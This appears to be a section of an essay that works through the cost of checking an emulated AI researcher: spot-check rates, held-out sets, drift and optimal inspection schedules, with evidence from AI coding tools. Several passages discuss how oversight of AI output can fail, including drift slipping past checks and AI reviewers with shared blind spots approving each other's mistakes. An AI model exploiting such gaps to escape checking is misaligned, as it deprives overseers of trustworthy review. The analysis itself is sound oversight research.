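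Later work drops the separate batches and has the cheap rater score everything. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the best share of cases to send to the expensive rater as well:

*p* = √( (*c_f*/*c_Y*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*) )

*E* is the average squared error of the review scores and *V* is the variance of the full scores. With the same times as before and *E* equal to a quarter of *V*, Ana would solve one in 11 of the problems she reviews. If *E* is above about 98 per cent of *V*, reviewing isn't worth even two hours and she should solve everything she checks. The paper also gives a rule for sending more of the uncertain cases to the more accurate rater, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased.

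In one of its experiments, which compared two chatbots, this rule reached a target precision with about 40 per cent of the usual budget. The expensive rater there was a larger AI model, and the team took the settings from similar comparisons it already had. Without such data, the researchers rated the first 200 cases in full to find them. For Ana, 200 fresh solutions would take 16,000 hours, or 16 years at 1,000 hours of research a year. A laboratory might borrow the settings from an emulation of another researcher, but nobody has collected such data yet.

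For plain verdicts of match or mismatch, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates how often the reviewer wrongly passes or wrongly fails an answer, and corrects for both errors. Suppose the reviewer passes 95 per cent of true matches and 40 per cent of mismatches. If 84 per cent of all answers pass, the mismatch rate is (0.95 − 0.84)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 20 per cent. The 40 per cent is hard to estimate because the only evidence for it comes from problems on which the emulation failed, and thirty fresh solutions would include about six of those. If the reviewer actually passed 20 per cent of mismatches, the mismatch rate would be 15 per cent, and if it passed 60 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. As the emulation improves, Ana finds fewer failures, so the laboratory has less evidence about how often its reviewer misses them.

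All these corrections apply to the average score. If the reviews are eight points too generous on average, the laboratory doesn't know whether the next answer to score 90 deserves it or is one of the few that deserve 40. If it is about to spend three years on one recommendation, it may still want Ana to solve that problem herself.

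## Whether the speedup survives the checking

The laboratory's gain from the emulation depends on how much faster it solves problems after counting the hours Ana spends on checking.

### The speedup with spot-checks

Let *T* be the hours Ana needs to solve a typical problem, and *r* the hours she needs to pose a problem to the emulation and read its answer. Without the emulation she spends *T* hours per solved problem. With it she spends *r* hours on every problem and another *T* hours on the share *p* that a colleague draws for a spot-check. The speedup is the ratio of the two:

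speedup = *T*/(*r* + *pT*) = 1/(*r*/*T* + *p*)

The table assumes that *r* is a twentieth of *T*, or four hours for an 80-hour problem.

| Spot-check rate *p* | Ana's hours per problem | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 20 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| 5% | 8 | 10 |
| 10% | 12 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 |
| 50% | 44 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 84 | 0.95 |

The speedup can't exceed 1/*p*, which is 20 at a rate of 5 per cent, however quickly Ana poses problems and reads answers. The figures are slightly too high, because about ten of the 80 hours are overhead that she would avoid if she were solving the problem for its own sake. Without the emulation she would need 70 hours, so the speedup at 5 per cent is nearer 8.8 than 10.

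The emulation's speed doesn't appear in the formula. At a rate of 5 per cent Ana gets through five problems a week, and an emulation that could answer 50 a week would be idle most of the time. To get the hoped-for hundredfold speedup, she would have to pose the problem, read the answer and do her share of the checking in 48 minutes per problem.

Reading time matters as much as the spot-check rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if people review everything it produces, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing, as when a program copies fields out of documents. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, and then the tool isn't worth using. Research answers can be slow to read. If Ana needs two days to read each one, *r*/*T* is 0.2, and the speedup is 5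 with no spot-checks and 4 with a rate of 5 per cent. If colleagues pose the problems and read the answers, her hours no longer include *r* and the speedup rises to 1/*p*, but the formula leaves out the colleagues' hours.

The formula also assumes that the emulation can take over everything Ana does. In an online exchange about AI and alignment research, one participant guessed that systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, without having interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work five to ten times. Another replied that such tasks would have to make up more than 90 per cent of the work, because people lose time communicating with the AI and because it makes mistakes. The arithmetic roughly supports the second participant. If the emulation takes a share *a* of Ana's work and she does the rest, the speedup is

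1/((1 − *a*) + *a*(*r*/*T* + *p*))

With *r*/*T* and *p* both at 5 per cent, handing over 90 per cent of the work gives a speedup of 5.3, and handing over 80 per cent gives 3.6. If the emulation can do only half of her work, the speedup stays below 2 even if checking takes no time.

### Spreading a held-out set over later problems

Ana solves a held-out set once, and the laboratory can spread the cost over all the problems the emulation answers afterwards. With *n* held-out problems and *N* later ones,

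speedup = 1/(*n*/*N* + *r*/*T*)

With 30 held-out problems, the speedup is 2.9 if the emulation answers 100 later problems and 12.5 if it answers 1,000. Ana doesn't save time overall until it has answered 32 later problems.

The larger figure requires the test to stay valid for about three years, the time Ana would need, working full-time, to solve 30 problems, pose 1,000 more and read the answers. She may change her mind about her subject before then. The next table again assumes that her views last two years, long enough for her to solve 52 problems without the emulation. She spends the first part of that time on the held-out set and the rest on posing problems and reading answers.

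| Held-out problems, all matched | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Later problems | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 840 | 16 |
| 20 | 14% | 640 | 12 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 440 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 240 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 40 | 0.8 |

Increasing the held-out problems from ten to 30 lowers the bound from 26 to 9.5 per cent and halves the speedup. Going from 30 to 50 lowers the bound by less than four points and leaves almost no time to use the emulation. The last column counts only the later problems. If the laboratory wanted the held-out problems solved anyway, Ana's solutions also count as output, and the speedup with 30 held-out problems is 9 instead of 8.5.

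The laboratory can spread the time spent on a held-out set only over later problems of the same kind. If it needs 30 held-out problems for each of three kinds, the speedup over 1,000 later problems drops from 12.5 to 7.1. If the research moves on to a new kind of problem after every 100, the speedup stays at 2.9, because each new set covers only 100 answers. A kind of problem that comes up fewer than 32 times isn't worth testing on this scale, and Ana should solve those problems herself. She could use sets of ten instead, which would give a speedup of 6.7 with 100 problems of each kind, but the emulation might be wrong on a quarter of the problems without the test showing it.

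If a laboratory tests the emulation first and spot-checks it afterwards, both checks reduce the speedup. With 30 held-out problems, 1,000 later problems and a spot-check rate of 5 per cent, the speedup is 7.7.

### The best spot-check rate

To weigh checking time against the bad answers that get through once the emulation drifts, the laboratory has to measure both in hours. Suppose that drift begins with chance *λ* on each problem, and that each bad answer costs *L* hours to put right. The emulation gives 1/*p* bad answers on average before Ana catches the drift, so the cost per problem is

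*r* + *pT* + *λL*/*p*

Raising *p* slightly adds checking time at the rate *T* and removes losses at the rate *λL*/*p*². The cost is lowest where these are equal, which gives the best rate:

*p\** = √(*λL*/*T*)

At this rate Ana's checking takes exactly as much time as the remaining bad answers waste, and the speedup, counting both, is 1/(*r*/*T* + 2√(*λL*/*T*)). The table assumes one drift per thousand problems and the same *r*/*T* as before.

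| Cost of one bad answer | Best spot-check rate | Bad answers per drift | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = *T*/10 | 1% | 100 | 14 |
| *L* = *T* | 3.2% | 32 | 8.8 |
| *L* = 10*T* | 10% | 10 | 4 |
| *L* = 100*T* | 32% | 3 | 1.5 |

The second row applies to an answer that Ana can replace by solving the problem herself. The last row is closer to a funding decision. If a bad recommendation sends one researcher to the wrong project for three years, it wastes about 6,000 hours, or 75 times *T*. The best rate is then 27 per cent and the net speedup only 1.7. This calculation treats the researcher's hours as equal to Ana's and every mismatch as a waste, although some recommendations she would not have made will turn out well.

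Engineers worked out this trade-off for machines whose failures show up only on inspection. In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, the best schedule minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from an unnoticed failure. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, also get a square root, but with an extra factor of two inside it because they inspect at planned times. On average, a regular inspection comes half an interval after the failure, and a random one comes a full interval after it. For Ana, regular checks would lower the best checking rate from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent when *L* equals *T*, and raise the net speedup from 8.8 to 10.6. She would gain this much only if drift made every answer bad. If it spoils one answer in ten, most of the delay in catching drift comes from checks that land on good answers, and a regular schedule prevents only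 about 5 per cent of the bad ones. That loss is small compared with the benefit of random checks, which the emulation can't predict.

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a bad answer. Kaio and Osaki also model inspections that sometimes miss a failure. If Ana's comparisons exposed only half of the bad answers, twice as many would get through at any rate. In the row where *L* equals *T*, the best rate would then rise to 4.5 per cent and the net speedup would fall to 7.2.

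False alarms have a similar effect. If they make Ana produce 14 extra fresh solutions for every 20 spot-checks, as in the earlier example, each spot-check takes her 1.7 times *T* on average. She should then check 2.4 per cent of the problems, and the net speedup is 7.5.

The delay in checking matters more, because a copy running at a hundred times Ana's speed answers about 100 problems during each check. If colleagues act on those answers at once, each drift lets through up to 100 more bad answers, whatever the spot-check rate. When *L* equals *T*, this cuts the net speedup from 8.8 to as little as 4.7.

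The formula also assumes that *λ* is much smaller than *p*, so that the emulation spends little time in a drifted state. If drift spoils one answer in ten and Ana checks 3.2 per cent of answers, she needs about 316 problems to catch it. The emulation would then be in a drifted state about a quarter of the time. The formula overstates the losses somewhat, because a new drift can't begin until she has dealt with the last one.

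The biggest uncertainty is *λ*. Dasgupta and Mandal (2008), in *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval*, study a factory that inspects one item out of every *m* and adjusts the process when it finds a defect. They warn that a poor estimate of how often the process goes wrong leads to the wrong interval and heavy losses. The square root reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't remove it. If Ana's laboratory believes that drift begins once in 1,000 problems and it really begins once in 100, the laboratory will check 3.2 per cent of answers instead of 10, and its net speedup will be 2.5 instead of 4. Nobody has measured *λ* for an emulated researcher. If drift does begin once in 1,000 problems, the laboratory would need three years, at 6.5 hours of Ana's time per problem, to work through enough problems to expect to see it once.

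A laboratory that can't estimate *L* could instead cap the share of bad answers that get through. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes policies that use a confidence score for each decision to keep the share of escaped errors below a target with as few audits as possible. The paper assumes that an audit always corrects an error. If Ana picks problems to check at random, without confidence scores, the share of bad answers is about *λ*/*p*, so she has to check 10 per cent of the problems to keep it at 1 per cent when *λ* is one in 1,000.

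All of this concerns drift, where catching one bad answer prevents many later ones. Spot-checks are worth much less if the emulation has been wrong at a constant rate *q* from the start. Ana then corrects only the answers she checks, and the cost per problem is *r* + *pT* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. This is linear in *p*, so the cost is lowest if she checks everything when *qL* is more than *T* and nothing when it is less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a reviewer who takes 27 minutes to check every line of a draft and loses ten hours if an error slips through. Checking everything is worthwhile when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. The paper tested this on an AI model reviewing AI-written drafts, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. The model checked more as the error rate rose, but it didn't switch sharply from nothing to everything. With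 a single lookup it found 32 per cent of the planted errors, against 15 per cent for a random lookup, so partial checks were also worth something. If Ana can tell which part of an answer is most likely to be wrong, she may likewise do better by checking that part of every answer than by checking every answer in full or none at all.

The laboratory can use the same comparison to decide what to do with old answers after it catches a drift. Dasgupta and Mandal quote a rule from earlier work that a factory should inspect earlier items if one inspection costs no more than the share of bad items times the cost of a bad item. If a tenth of the emulation's recent answers are bad, Ana should solve those problems again only if a bad answer costs at least ten times as much as a fresh solution. Dasgupta and Mandal point out that this rule is circular for factories, and the laboratory has the same problem.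 It needs to know the share of bad answers to decide whether to recheck the old ones, but rechecking them is the most direct way to find that share.

### What happened to software companies

No one has measured the speedup from an emulated researcher. The nearest evidence comes from programmers who use AI coding assistants, which don't imitate a particular person. Reviewers can judge whether the code is good by reading it and running tests, without writing it again. This takes less work than Ana's check, but checking still limited how much the programmers gained.

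*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise was a general trend, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied an individual developer's output by 1.46.

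The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by checking less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance, even after the researchers allowed for their size.

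The company kept its speedup by lowering *r*, but it isn't clear whether quality fell as a result. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the company as a nearly ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and consider their estimates an upper bound for other companies.

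Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools together, developers made 180 per cent more commits, which are small bundles of changes. They worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that people can install. Across four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

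Their explanation is that each stage of the work needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, and that neither replaces the other easily. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25. A value of 1 or more would mean that unlimited code could raise output without limit, and a value of 0 that extra code is useless without extra human effort. For values below 1, their model gives the largest possible gain at the next stage as

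(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

where *σ* is the elasticity and *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input of code rises by 1 per cent. With *σ* at 0.25 and *θ* at one half, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 per cent. With *θ* at 0.9 it would roughly double it.

The calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which makes the limit tighter than Ana's. She can stop solving problems and give all her time to posing, reading and checking, and the formula for her speedup assumes that she does. The developers could also have moved some of their saved time to reviews and releases, and the 30 per cent rise in releases presumably includes the effect of any time they did move. Demirer and colleagues caution that their numbers may not carry over to other fields. I expect the bottleneck to carry over better than the size of the gain,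 because a bottleneck needs only one stage that people can't speed up, and producing fresh solutions is such a stage.

### Whether checking costs stay small

The best argument that checking will stay cheap is that copies can share it. If a thousand identical copies of Ana's emulation are at work, one held-out set tests them all, and *N* in the formula becomes the number of problems that all of them answer. Sharing also helps with drift that comes from changes in Ana's own views, because she changes her mind a certain number of times a year, however many problems the copies answer. Suppose that this happens once a year and the copies answer *Q* problems in that time. The chance of drift per problem is then 1/*Q*, and the best number of spot-checks a year is

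√(*QL*/*T*)

A hundredfold increase in output requires only ten times as many checks, so the cost of checking per problem falls to a tenth.

In a year of 2,080 hours, Ana can produce 26 fresh solutions if she does nothing else. With *L* equal to *T*, that is the best number of checks for 676 problems. If the copies answer 10,000 problems, the best number is 100, which would take her almost four years. With only 26 checks, she catches a change after 385 bad answers on average. If colleagues do all the posing and reading, and each bad answer loses as much time as one fresh solution takes, the speedup is about 24. If each loses ten times as much, it is 2.6. Having many copies therefore helps a lot on problems where mistakes are quick to fix, but most of the advantage is gone where fixing them takes a long time.

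A laboratory could also set a fixed number of checks instead of a rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes regular audits to make sure that people still understand what automated research produces. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits in three months have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, however much work there is. That number is practical if each audit takes a few hours, but Ana would need 34 weeks to produce 17 fresh solutions, and three months is only 13 weeks. She could produce six in that time, which would give her an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one bad answer if a quarter were bad, but only a 47 per cent chance if a tenth were.

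Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking to dominate. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time and experience limit how cheaply people can verify the result. The gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening, and firms can profit from using unchecked work. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that using AI to check AI doesn't close the gap, because systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's mistakes. This is a serious worry for Ana's emulation, since a reviewer built on the same language model may accept the emulation's errors. The paper is theoretical, though, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved most of its review to AI without any visible rise in defects so far.

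Catalini and colleagues describe the whole economy, where much of the work is routine, but the problems most worth giving an emulated researcher are the ones least like those anyone has checked. Wentworth argued that useful research has to go beyond existing writing. On a new kind of problem, the old held-out set is a poor guide to accuracy and copies have no existing checks to share. A bad answer is also probably more likely than average, and it may mislead all the laboratory's later work.

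Unfamiliar problems greatly reduce the speedup even if they are rare. Suppose that Ana's emulation reaches a speedup of 12.5 on familiar problems and that she solves the unfamiliar ones herself until there are enough of them to justify a test. If a tenth of the laboratory's problems are unfamiliar, the overall speedup is 5.8. If a fifth are, it is 3.8, and it could not exceed 5 even if the emulation's answers to familiar problems took no time to check or read.
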